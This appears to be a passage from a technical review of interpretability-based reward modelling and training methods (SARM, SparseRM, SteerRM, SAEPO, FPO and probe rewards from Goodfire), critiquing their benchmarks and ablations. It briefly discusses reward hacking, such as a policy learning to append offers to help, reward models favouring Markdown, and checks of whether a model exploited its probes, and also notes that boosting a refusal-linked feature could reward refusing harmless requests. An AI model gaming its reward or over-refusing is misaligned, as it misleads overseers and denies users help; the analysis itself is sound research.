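The ETH Zürich students corrected the scores of existing reward models. Other researchers have put features inside the reward model, so that the features produce the score. Zhang and colleagues did this with SARM (sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. At the same conference, Liu and colleagues presented SparseRM, which uses an SAE only to select the inputs to a small scoring network. *SteerRM* (March 2026) needs no training. It deletes ten formatting features from the hidden states of an already trained reward model each time that model scores a response.

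### How SARM works

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. They built the reward model in four steps:

1. They ran the language model over 50 million passages of web text and trained a TopK SAE on hidden states from its middle layer. For the 8B model, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. They used only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark, for the same reason as in SAFER.
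2. They inserted the SAE's encoder into the language model at that layer and froze it. They discarded the decoder and all the layers above.
3. They added a linear head with one weight for each feature.
4. They trained the head and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 preference pairs, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

The reward is then the sum of each feature's activation at the last token of the response times its learned weight. Splitting an ordinary reward into feature contributions leaves a remainder from the SAE's reconstruction error, but this sum has none because SARM's head takes only the code as input. However, the head can't use anything the SAE misses. Training can partly make up for this, since the layers below the encoder can learn to shift the hidden states so that the features carry information the head can use. But a feature may then respond to different text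 than it did when the SAE was trained.

### Labels and weights

Zhang and colleagues labelled the features only after training the reward model. They ran it on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, code, maths and safety, and collected the passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then rated how consistent the passages were on a scale from 1 to 5 and briefly explained its rating. These are four of the features in the paper:

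| Label | Weight | One of the passages that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A chemistry calculation with a boxed answer |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | Advice to delete the logs of a hack |

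The weights have the signs we would hope for, which is some evidence that the labels are sensible, because the weights come from preference data and the labels come from GPT-4o reading text. But the researchers give the weights of only ten labelled features and don't report how often a feature's sign fits its label across the whole SAE. We also can't infer much from the size of a weight alone, since a feature's contribution depends on how strongly it fires, and the examples don't include activation strengths.

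Some of the labels fit their passages only loosely, such as the ethics label on an offer to answer further questions. Zhang and colleagues' appendix also lists a "General advice" feature with a weight of +0.000763. One of its passages, a remark that some approach makes code reusable, appears under "Calculations and programming" as well. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their labels predict activations on new text, a test that Cunningham and colleagues did run on theirs.

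As with any learned head, the labels have no effect on the scores. Labelling after training still helps describe the features as they behave in the finished reward model, because training changes the lower layers and might make earlier labels out of date.

### Benchmark scores with real and random features

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2 and took the scores of other models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They also trained two variants of the largest SARM. One uses an SAE trained on all tokens instead of the last token of each sentence, and the other replaces the SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

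| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM-4B, SAE trained on all tokens | 4.3 | 71.5 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 | 64.2 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 | 62.5 |

SARM-4B has the highest score, although it is about half the size of the 8B models because it uses only half of Llama's layers. It leads Skywork-Llama-8B by 1.8 points. The overall score averages six categories, and about 1.3 points of the lead come from one of them, Ties, which covers questions with several equally good answers. Skywork scores higher on safety (94.2 against 91.3) and factuality (69.7 against 68.5).

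The two smaller versions come from Llama 3.2 3B, with the encoder at layer 14 or 21 of 28. They score lower than every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4o at 64.9. Zhang and colleagues call them competitive for their size, but the comparison includes no ordinary reward model of that size. The 11-point gap between SARM-2B and SARM-4B suggests the underlying language model matters far more than the SAE.

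The version with a random encoder scores 68.4, better than ArmoRM and close to several other 8B reward models, even though its features mean nothing. This is probably because training still adjusts about four billion parameters below the encoder. A linear head on a random linear layer is also just a linear function of the hidden state, so unless the random layer kept the TopK rule, which is unclear from the paper, this version is an ordinary reward model with half the layers. A good benchmark score therefore can't show that the features match their labels.

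The trained encoder adds 5.2 points, so the SAE's directions suit this task better than random ones. The gain may have nothing to do with the features being interpretable. Random directions ignore how hidden states vary, so any encoder fitted to real hidden states might do better. An encoder made from principal components, which aren't meant to be interpretable, would have been a useful control. Another would have been the same half of Llama with a plain linear head, trained on the same pairs, to show whether the features reduce or improve accuracy.

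The benefit of training the SAE on the ends of sentences is less certain. This training adds 2.1 points, over half of which again comes from Ties. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the 3B model, SAEs with 8 to 32 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions scored between 62.5 and 63.9, with no steady trend. Changing the number of active features from 48 to 240 gave scores between 62.0 and 62.9. Differences of about a point therefore seem to be noise, and 2.1 points is not much larger. The encoder's position has a much bigger effect. The score was 36.2 with the encoder at layer 7 and 53.6 with it at layer 10.

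### Changing the weight of a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether editing one weight can change SARM's preferences. They applied the contrast score from SAFER to the safety pairs in RM-Bench to find the feature most associated with the safer responses. They then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards clearly rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses.

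The rise is guaranteed, because increasing the feature's weight must shift the score of every response in which the feature fires. The test therefore shows only that the feature fires mostly on safe responses to safety prompts. This is still useful evidence, because the researchers chose the feature on one dataset and it remained selective on another.

However, the results don't show that the edit made the reward model better at judging safety. Showing that would require comparing how often it preferred the safer response before and after the edit, but Zhang and colleagues report only how the scores changed. They also grouped the rejected responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts, so a rise in the rewards for unsafe responses could be hard to see.

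The paper describes the feature only as safety-related. Safe responses to dangerous requests are often refusals, so a feature that fires on phrases such as "I can't help with that" could produce much the same result. Increasing that feature's weight would then also reward a model for refusing harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a language model against SARM. Their claim of better "alignment performance" refers to the benchmark, which uses fixed responses. A model in reinforcement learning would write new responses. If an offer to answer further questions activates a feature with a positive weight, the model could learn to end every response with such an offer. With SARM, a person could notice this by reading each feature's contribution to the reward, then lower that feature's weight, which is harder with an ordinary reward model. But nobody has tested whether this works.

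### SparseRM's selected directions

In SparseRM, Liu and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train only a small network with 512 hidden units, which turns the 256 dot products with selected SAE directions into a score. Training uses a margin loss, max(0, γ − (s_w − s_l)), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and worse responses. The loss is zero when s_w exceeds s_l by at least γ.

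The researchers trained a separate reward model on only about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets: SafeRLHF (general safety), Red-Teaming (hostile prompts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They used public SAEs and hidden states from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. To see what the SAE contributes, they also trained reward models on other inputs from the same layer. The table shows how often each model scored the better response higher.

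| Input to the reward model | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Dot products with selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

The full hidden state did as well as the selected directions or slightly better, while the SAE activations did about as well as random directions. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because only a few of the selected features are active for any one response, so most of the inputs are zero. This fits the RAGLens results on hallucinations, where values from before the activation function also did better than the sparse code.

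Choosing the right directions instead of random ones improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Using the margin loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss improved it by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

SparseRM trains about 0.13 million parameters. The reward models Liu and colleagues compared it with train 39 to 108 million, even though they use LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Most of this reduction comes from not adapting the language model, rather than from using the SAE. A Gemma 2 9B hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so the same small network applied directly to the hidden state would have about 1.8 million parameters. Scoring a response still requires running the first 31 layers of Gemma.

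Liu and colleagues looked up the labels of the top ten features for TruthfulQA and concluded that four relate to judging whether a statement is correct: "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". The last has no obvious connection to correctness. The labels also explain less about the score than they do in SARM, because the scoring network is nonlinear and its inputs can be large even when the corresponding features are inactive.

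### SparseRM as a filter for training data

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used their reward model to train language models, though only to filter the data. In each round, the language model wrote a "correct" and an "incorrect" answer to every question. The reward model scored both, and the researchers discarded the pair if the "correct" answer scored lower. They then trained the language model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without using a reward during training. They ran five rounds and reported the best checkpoint.

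For the safety datasets, the measure is how often the trained model gives the better of two held-out responses a higher probability. For TruthfulQA, it is how often the model gives the highest probability to the correct choice. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B with different filters:

| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| Standard reward model | 78.7% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
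| Reward model on full hidden states | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| GeneralizableRM | 78.9% | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| GRAM | 79.3% | 60.7% | 64.7% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

SparseRM was the best filter on two of the three datasets, but the differences are small. It beat the reward model on full hidden states by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The safety test sets have 1,000 pairs, so a score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and each result is the best of five rounds. Filtering made a bigger difference for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where SparseRM raised the SafeRLHF score from 73.4% to 79.5% and GeneralizableRM raised it to 79.4%. Filtering therefore seems to help, but the choice between good filters makes little difference.

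Liu and colleagues think SparseRM does better than the full hidden state because it generalizes better to answers that differ from its training data. They found that the 256 dot products for generated answers had a higher cosine similarity to those for the training data than the raw hidden states did. This is weak evidence, because discarding information can also raise the similarity, and a reward model that reduced every response to the same vector would score perfectly but be useless. Comparing the accuracy of both reward models on hand-checked generated pairs would have tested the explanation directly.

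A reward model may also be able to do well on the Red-Teaming pairs by preferring longer, more formal answers, and none of the comparison methods is based on length. In one of the examples in the prompt that generates these pairs, a user asks how to steal clothes from a shop. The "correct" answer is a formal refusal that mentions ethics and the law, and the "incorrect" one is "You can't steal clothes," which is shorter but not more harmful. Liu and colleagues also don't report whether the training made the language models less helpful on ordinary requests.

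### Removing formatting features from finished reward models

Many reward models prefer responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text, even when the plain response is better. *SteerRM* addresses this by finding and removing the features involved, without training anything.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write questions and Markdown answers, then produce plain versions by removing only the markup. After filtering, they had 500 pairs, split evenly between chat, reasoning, maths and code. They ran the reward model on both versions and averaged each SAE feature's activation over the ordinary tokens. For each feature, they computed

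score = mean difference / (spread of the difference + ε)

The difference is the feature's average activation on the Markdown version minus its average on the plain version. The researchers rescaled the mean and the spread to between 0 and 1 across all layers. The term ε is a small constant. A feature with a rescaled mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.9 scores only about 1 because it responds less consistently.

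The method keeps the ten features with the highest scores across the first ten layers. When the reward model scores a response, the method computes the SAE code in the layers that contain these features, sets them to zero, and replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. This increases computation by about 10% to 15%.

The features the method found include one that fires on the asterisks around bold text, although its automatic label is about highlighting key features of items. Another fires on headings and code blocks, but its label is about installing software. Someone choosing features by their labels could have missed both. Choosing them with paired examples works better here because the pairs differ only in the property of interest.

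RM-Bench measures the formatting problem directly. Compared with the incorrect response, the correct response has better formatting in Easy comparisons, the same formatting in Normal ones, and worse formatting in Hard ones. The table shows accuracy before and after applying the method to six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and one based on Gemma 2 2B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
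|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| RewardBench 2 base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2 instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
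| GRM (Gemma) | 87.6 → 83.3 | 68.2 → 68.1 | 39.1 → 44.8 | 65.0 → 65.4 |

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose in every model, by 7.3 points on average for the Llama-based ones. Accuracy on Easy comparisons fell by 5.1 points, as we should expect, because the reward models had been using formatting as a shortcut to the right answer. The clearest side effect is that accuracy also fell on Normal comparisons, where formatting can't help or hurt, by 1 point on average and by 2.2 points for QRM.

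The method reduces the effect of formatting but doesn't eliminate it, as the researchers claim it does. If formatting no longer mattered, Easy and Hard comparisons should be about equally difficult, but the average gap between them in the six Llama-based models only fell from 42 points to about 30. The researchers also don't report a simple baseline that strips the Markdown from every response with a script before scoring it. This baseline needs no SAE and doesn't edit the hidden states.

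They compared their method with a direct edit to the hidden states. For each of several layers, they took the average difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions, and subtracted it from the hidden state of every token, whether or not the token had any formatting. This reduced average accuracy to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that an SAE is necessary. But the subtraction was probably too strong. In the Skywork model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy comparisons and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, so the model now strongly preferred plain text. Subtracting a fraction of the difference, or removing only the part of each hidden state that points in its direction, would have been a fairer test.

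The method also replaces hidden states with reconstructions, which can change the score even when no feature is deleted. In the first ten layers, this alone changed the Skywork model's reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. The reconstructions became much worse after layer 9, probably because the SAEs come from the base version of Llama and the reward models differ more from it in later layers.

The researchers don't report RM-Bench accuracy for reconstruction without deletion, but another of their tests suggests that reconstruction doesn't explain the gains. When they chose features for the Skywork model using 100 pairs instead of the usual 500, six of the ten features stayed the same, but accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. Accuracy on Easy and Normal comparisons changed by less than 1 point. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on a few particular features.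 The researchers call the 100-pair results comparable to the default, which is true of the overall average but not of the Hard comparisons the method is meant to improve.

Features chosen for one reward model don't transfer safely to another. Deleting the Skywork features from the other five Llama-based models raised accuracy on Hard comparisons in all five but lowered the overall average in four. In Tulu 3, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy comparisons and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal comparisons. The drop on Normal comparisons means that the deleted features also carried information that Tulu 3 used to judge content.

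The researchers also tried the method on politeness. They took 200 maths and code pairs and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and deleting politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Each change amounts to about ten pairs, so the test is only a first indication that the method works for other superficial cues.

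### What the three methods need

The three methods ask for very different amounts of data and training:

| | SARM | SparseRM | *SteerRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A language model | A language model | A finished reward model |
| SAE | Trained for the purpose | Public | Public |
| Examples | About 80,000 preference pairs | About 1,000 preference pairs per task | 500 pairs with and without the unwanted property |
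| Parameters trained, apart from the SAE | About 4 billion for SARM-4B | 0.13 million | None |
| Cost of scoring | Half of the language model's layers, plus the encoder | All layers up to the SAE | The whole reward model, plus 10–15% |
| Can a person trace the score to features? | Yes, as an exact sum | Only partly | No |
| Used in training a language model? | No | Yes, to filter pairs | No |

SARM is the only one of the three methods that fully explains each score, but it also takes the most compute. Zhang and colleagues report 40 hours on a consumer graphics card to train the SAE and 40 hours on a data-centre card to train the reward model, which is still modest for a model of this size. SparseRM suits someone with few labelled pairs and one narrow goal, although a small network on the full hidden state would take nearly as little compute and be about as accurate. Deleting features makes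 sense only when the flaw is already known and someone can write pairs of responses that differ only in that flaw. This is easy for Markdown but much harder for flattery, because removing the flattery usually changes the content too.

The benchmark results can't show which method is best because the methods were tested on different data. Zhang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, Liu and colleagues used their own splits of three datasets, and the formatting study used RM-Bench.

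## Training language models on signals from their features

Liu and colleagues used SAE directions to choose a language model's training pairs, but trained it with ordinary DPO. Three other groups included a signal from inside the model in the training objective. Zhao and colleagues used SAE codes to assign credit to each token of an answer. Yin and colleagues penalised a model when its features moved away from those of a reference model. Prasad and colleagues used the scores of probes, which read hidden states without an SAE, as a reward.

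### How SAEPO gives each token its own credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. SAEPO, Zhao and colleagues' method, adds a second number that differs from token to token. For each question the model writes eight answers, and a program checks the final results. The method then works as follows:

1. It splits the answers into correct and incorrect ones. If all eight fall on the same side, there is nothing to compare, and the question gets no SAE signal.
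2. It passes the hidden state of every generated token through an SAE to get that token's code. The SAE learned from ordinary web text before the reinforcement learning began, and it stays frozen.
3. It compares each token's code with the codes of all tokens in each of the other answers, using the cosine, and turns the results into one similarity score per answer.
4. It averages these scores over the correct answers and over the incorrect ones, leaving out the answer the token comes from, and takes the difference.
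5. It standardises the differences over the whole batch and adds them to the usual credit.

The similarity between a token and another answer h is a weighted average of the cosines c_u with each of that answer's tokens u:

m_h = Σ w_u c_u, where w_u = exp(c_u / τ) / Σ_v exp(c_v / τ)

The constant τ is 0.05, so the closest matches get nearly all the weight. If an answer has three tokens with cosines of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, and m_h is 0.89. The tokens can be anywhere in the answer, because two answers may reach the same intermediate result at different points.

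The token's score and its final credit are then

S = ρ × (average m_h over correct answers − average m_h over incorrect answers)

credit = A + α × (S − μ) / σ

A is the usual GRPO advantage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S over all scored tokens in the batch. The weight ρ is twice the size of the smaller group divided by the number of answers, so it is 1 for an even split and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. The constant α is 2.

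Suppose two of eight answers are right. Each right answer then has a usual credit of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and ρ is 0.5. Suppose also that μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.04. Three tokens might come out like this:

| Token | Similarity to correct answers | Similarity to incorrect answers | S | Standardised | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.73 + 4.0 = 5.73 |
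| In a right answer | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.04 | −1.5 | 1.73 − 3.0 = −1.27 |
| In a wrong answer | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.58 + 1.5 = 0.92 |

Training now makes the second token less likely even though its answer was right, and the third more likely even though its answer was wrong. The SAE term will often outweigh the checker's result like this, because it has a standard deviation of 2 across the scored tokens, while the usual credit has a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

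Zhao and colleagues label features only to describe their results, not as part of the method. On geometry problems, the features with the highest average scores fired on words for spherical shapes and coordinate systems, and those with the lowest fired on "if", pronouns and punctuation. They take this as a sign that the signal favours tokens central to the reasoning.

Answer length could produce part of this pattern. m_h is close to the best match in an answer, so a common word such as "we" has more chances of a close match in a longer answer. If wrong answers tend to be longer, common words will look typical of wrong answers. None of Zhao and colleagues' tests controls for length, or for whether an answer is finished, which confounded the reward-filtered SAE of Nagilla and colleagues.

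### What SAEPO adds to accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained base versions of three open models on about 40,000 maths problems and, separately, on coding problems. They used GRPO and its close relative GSPO, which limits the size of the update per whole answer instead of per token. The table shows the average accuracy in percent without and with the SAE term.

| Model and algorithm | Six maths benchmarks | Two code benchmarks |
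|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 → 38.68 | 8.47 → 9.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 → 39.55 | 7.69 → 8.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 48.43 → 49.97 | 12.11 → 17.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 47.73 → 50.15 | 13.03 → 16.60 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 35.29 → 41.92 | 8.25 → 10.32 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSPO | 41.71 → 43.07 | 10.16 → 12.08 |

All twelve averages rose. The largest maths gain, 6.63 points for OLMo with GRPO, is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since plain GSPO reached 41.71% on the same model. The largest code gain, for Qwen3-4B with GRPO, came from LeetCode, where the model solved 52 of 228 problems instead of 25. It did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, the other code benchmark.

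The maths averages also give equal weight to six benchmarks of very different sizes. For Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, nearly half of the 3.12-point gain comes from AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, where the SAE version solved seven more. If every problem counts equally, the gain is about 2.0 points, from 53.4% to 55.4%.

The gain on this model is larger than the random variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Plain GRPO averaged 36.03% (standard deviation 0.41), and the SAE version averaged 39.32% (standard deviation 0.58). THR, the best of three rival methods for crediting single tokens, averaged 36.77%. The SAE version scored highest with every seed.

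To find out how much the features matter, the researchers replaced them with other signals in the same procedure, running each version once on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The two groups of SAE codes come from SAEs trained on different text.

| Signal added to the usual credit | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 35.56 |
| How often each token appears in right and wrong answers (KTAE) | 34.73 |
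| Raw hidden states | 36.53 |
| SAE codes, SAE trained on web text | 38.68 |
| The same SAE codes with the sign reversed | 25.48 |
| SAE codes, SAE trained on the model's maths answers | 40.12 |
| Codes from an autoencoder without sparsity, same answers | 38.50 |
| Codes from a network trained to predict right and wrong, same answers | 35.40 |

Raw hidden states gave barely higher accuracy than plain GRPO, which ranged from 35.56% to 36.29% across seeds. This is some of the better evidence that the SAE encoding itself is useful, though the comparison may understate how well raw states can work. Raw states often share a large common component, which makes their cosine similarities nearly equal, and the researchers kept the procedure the same when they swapped the signal. Subtracting the mean hidden state first and retuning τ and α for raw states would have made a stronger baseline.

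The autoencoder without sparsity also raised accuracy, by about 3 points, compared with 4.5 for the SAE trained on the same text. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning a wider representation of the hidden states, whether or not its units are readable. The extra 1.6 points from sparsity are based on only one run of each autoencoder.

Reversing the sign of the signal lowered performance by ten points, which shows that the signal strongly affects training and that its direction carries information. The drop doesn't show what that information is, because a reversed signal penalizes any resemblance to right answers, including in length and layout as well as in reasoning.

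The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Across 21 variations of the layer, sparsity, similarity measure and constants, accuracy stayed between 35.8% and 39.3%. The researchers ran these variations on the same six benchmarks as the main comparison, so if they chose any defaults from these results, the main result would look slightly too good. For at least one setting, τ, accuracy was higher at 0.02 than at the value they used.

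The SAE term adds about 1.1 seconds to each 81-second GRPO step, and the finished model doesn't need the SAE. With the term, Qwen3-1.7B reached plain GRPO's final training accuracy in 1.35 hours instead of 5.66. But the SAE took 8.1 GPU-hours to train, so it saves time overall only if reused for further runs.

### Whether the score follows correct reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also worked out what the score measures. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. For the answer up to some token, let k̄ be its average similarity to a randomly sampled answer, and let P_k be the success rate when each sampled answer counts in proportion to its similarity. Before the weight ρ and the standardisation, the expected score is

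k̄ / (p(1 − p)) × (P_k − p)

Suppose half of the sampled answers are right, and the token's average similarity is 0.8 to right answers and 0.6 to wrong ones. Then k̄ is 0.7, P_k is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the formula gives 0.7/0.25 × 0.07 = 0.2, which is the difference between the two similarities. The score is positive when answers that resemble this one are right more often than average.

Useful credit depends on the chance that the model will reach a right answer from the current point in its solution. The theory therefore requires the assumption that similarity-weighted success tracks this chance, and Zhao and colleagues say that good reconstruction and sparsity don't establish it. The assumption could easily fail. For example, a solution that confuses the radius with the diameter in its second line and then proceeds like a textbook may look very similar to right answers, although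 it will almost certainly end in a wrong one.

Their analysis removes one worry. On average, an update depends only on how the score differs between possible next tokens at the same point, so a penalty on "we" has no average effect if every likely alternative would have received the same penalty. The remaining update combines a push towards a higher success rate with an error term. It is certain to help only if the error is smaller than that push, and the researchers don't claim that it always is.

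The researchers tested the link directly by editing single steps, starting from 1,864 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, either put one error into a correct step (such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25) or repaired an incorrect one. Qwen3-32B then judged both versions without knowing which was which, which left 304 introduced errors and 120 repairs. For each edit, the researchers measured how much the score of the edited tokens changed, in standard deviations of the scores within that answer. They also cut both versions off right after the edit and had the model finish each one 32 times.

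| Edit | Change in score (95% interval) | Share of continuations ending right |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | −0.58 (−0.70 to −0.47) | 74% → 17% |
| Repair an error | +0.16 (+0.06 to +0.25) | 15% → 32% |

Both scores moved in the right direction. The two kinds of edit changed the score and the success rate in similar proportions, about three and a half to one. This is better evidence than the benchmark gains because the edits leave the rest of the answer the same.

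The effects are small, though. Turning a sound step into a fatal mistake changes the score by 0.58 standard deviations, which is less than its normal variation from token to token, and repairs change it much less. The averages also don't show whether the edits that did the most damage lowered the score the most. The test would have been more informative if it had included edits that reword a step without changing whether it is right, and if it had also scored the original edits with raw hidden states.

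### Holding features in place during preference training

SAEPO uses features to push the model in a direction, while Yin and colleagues use them to limit how far training moves it. Training on preference pairs can pull a model far from where it started, and methods differ in how they prevent this. DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model. SimPO drops the reference and requires the better answer to score higher than the worse one by a fixed margin, which saves memory but can make training unstable. TDPO adds a penalty on changes in next-token probabilities, which limits how far the model moves but requires comparing the trained and reference models over the whole vocabulary at every position.

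Yin and colleagues' method, FPO, replaces that comparison with the penalty on pooled feature activations from the worked example earlier in the report. It minimises −log sigmoid(u), with

u = β log π(y_w) / |y_w| − β log π(y_l) / |y_l| − γ − δ

Here y_w and y_l are the better and worse responses, π(y) is the probability the model gives to a response, |y| is the response's length in tokens and β is a constant. The margin γ is the same length-adjusted difference computed with the reference model, so each pair has its own margin. The last term is

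δ = a (β D_l − β D_w)

where D_l and D_w measure how far the features have moved on the worse and the better response, and a sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose D_l is 0.5, D_w is 0.2, a is 0.5 and β is 1. Then δ is 0.15. If u would otherwise be 1, it falls to 0.85, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.36.

Training treats D_w as a constant, a choice the method takes from TDPO. The model can therefore reduce δ only by reducing D_l, so the penalty limits how much the features change on the worse response but not on the better one. That makes sense if the aim is to make bad answers less likely without disturbing how the model processes them.

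Most of the saving comes from comparing a small number of feature activations instead of next-token probabilities. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than 50 of the SAE's 16,000 features have sizeable activations at once. The reference results are also small enough to compute once and store, so the reference model doesn't have to take up memory during training. Yin and colleagues report that the method uses 17.6% less computation than an improved version of TDPO. This saving is much smaller than the difference in the number of values would suggest, probably because most of the computation goes into running and updating the language model itself.

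The method's reported win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, were up to 5 points higher than those of other methods, and its output remained about as varied. The gain in quality is surprising because the method was designed to save computation. But we can't credit it to sparse features without a comparison with the same penalty on pooled raw hidden states, which have only a few thousand numbers and would take up little more storage. The penalty also covers only what the SAE captures at its layer, so the model can drift freely in the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild.

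### Rewards from probes on a frozen model

SAEPO still needs a program that can check answers, and no such program exists for most of what people want from a language model, such as not making things up in a long answer about history. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer factual errors in this setting, using rewards from probes.

The labels for the probes came from long answers that Gemma wrote, four to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, then listed the checkable claims in each answer, about 65 on average, and checked each claim twice by web search. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were unclear. The researchers call the unsupported claims hallucinations.

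Gemma then received each of its 1.1 million unsupported claims again and either kept, corrected or retracted it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections were right, compared with 69% of the retractions.

With these labels the researchers trained four probes on the hidden states of the original Gemma:

- One finds the claims in a text, token by token.
- One estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported.
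- One grades corrections.
- One grades retractions.

These probes are larger than the logistic regressions that "probe" has mostly meant so far. The claim finder is a small four-layer transformer, and the correction grader was trained on about 489,000 graded corrections. The experiment therefore doesn't test the paper's argument that probes need fewer examples.

During training, Gemma writes answers, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably unsupported. The model then makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. The reward for a correction is the grading probe's probability that it fixes the error. The reward for a retraction is at most 0.65, because retracting is easier than knowing the right fact. Unreadable attempts get −0.2, and vague attempts or keeping the claim get 0. The original Gemma judges whether an attempt is readable and specific.

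The grading probes use the hidden states of the original, frozen Gemma as it processes the new text, not those of the model in training. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

### The three parts of the 58 per cent

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The system combines the trained model with probes that keep running as it writes an answer. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible corrections or retractions, and the system inserts the best one into the answer before the model continues. The numbers below are averages over three training runs, graded by Gemini with web search.

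| | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, answering on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after counting which claims the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from the model by itself. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. After reading a correction of its own text, a model makes fewer unsupported claims, partly because it makes slightly fewer claims overall (59 per answer instead of 64). The last 13 points are the claims that the corrections fixed or withdrew, minus the true claims that they spoiled.

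The untrained model already had 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so reinforcement learning accounts for a bit under half of the total reduction. Ordinary supervised training on the graded corrections and retractions gave a 39% reduction in the same set-up.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that, once the probes exist, computing the reward costs $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, against $344,064 for having Gemini grade every attempt by web search. This leaves out the cost of labels for the probes. At the same price of $35 per 1,000 searches, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions would add roughly $58,000. Gemini grading would still cost five or six times as much, and a second training run could reuse the probes.

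### Did the model learn to exploit the probes?

Gemini, not the probes, graded the final answers. Without picking the best of 32 attempts, the model fixed about 17% of correctly flagged claims, up from 4%, and properly retracted 36%, up from 13%. These gains are the best evidence that the model didn't merely learn to write text that scores well on the probes. Gemini provided the labels for both the probes and the evaluation, so its mistakes could still have affected both. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

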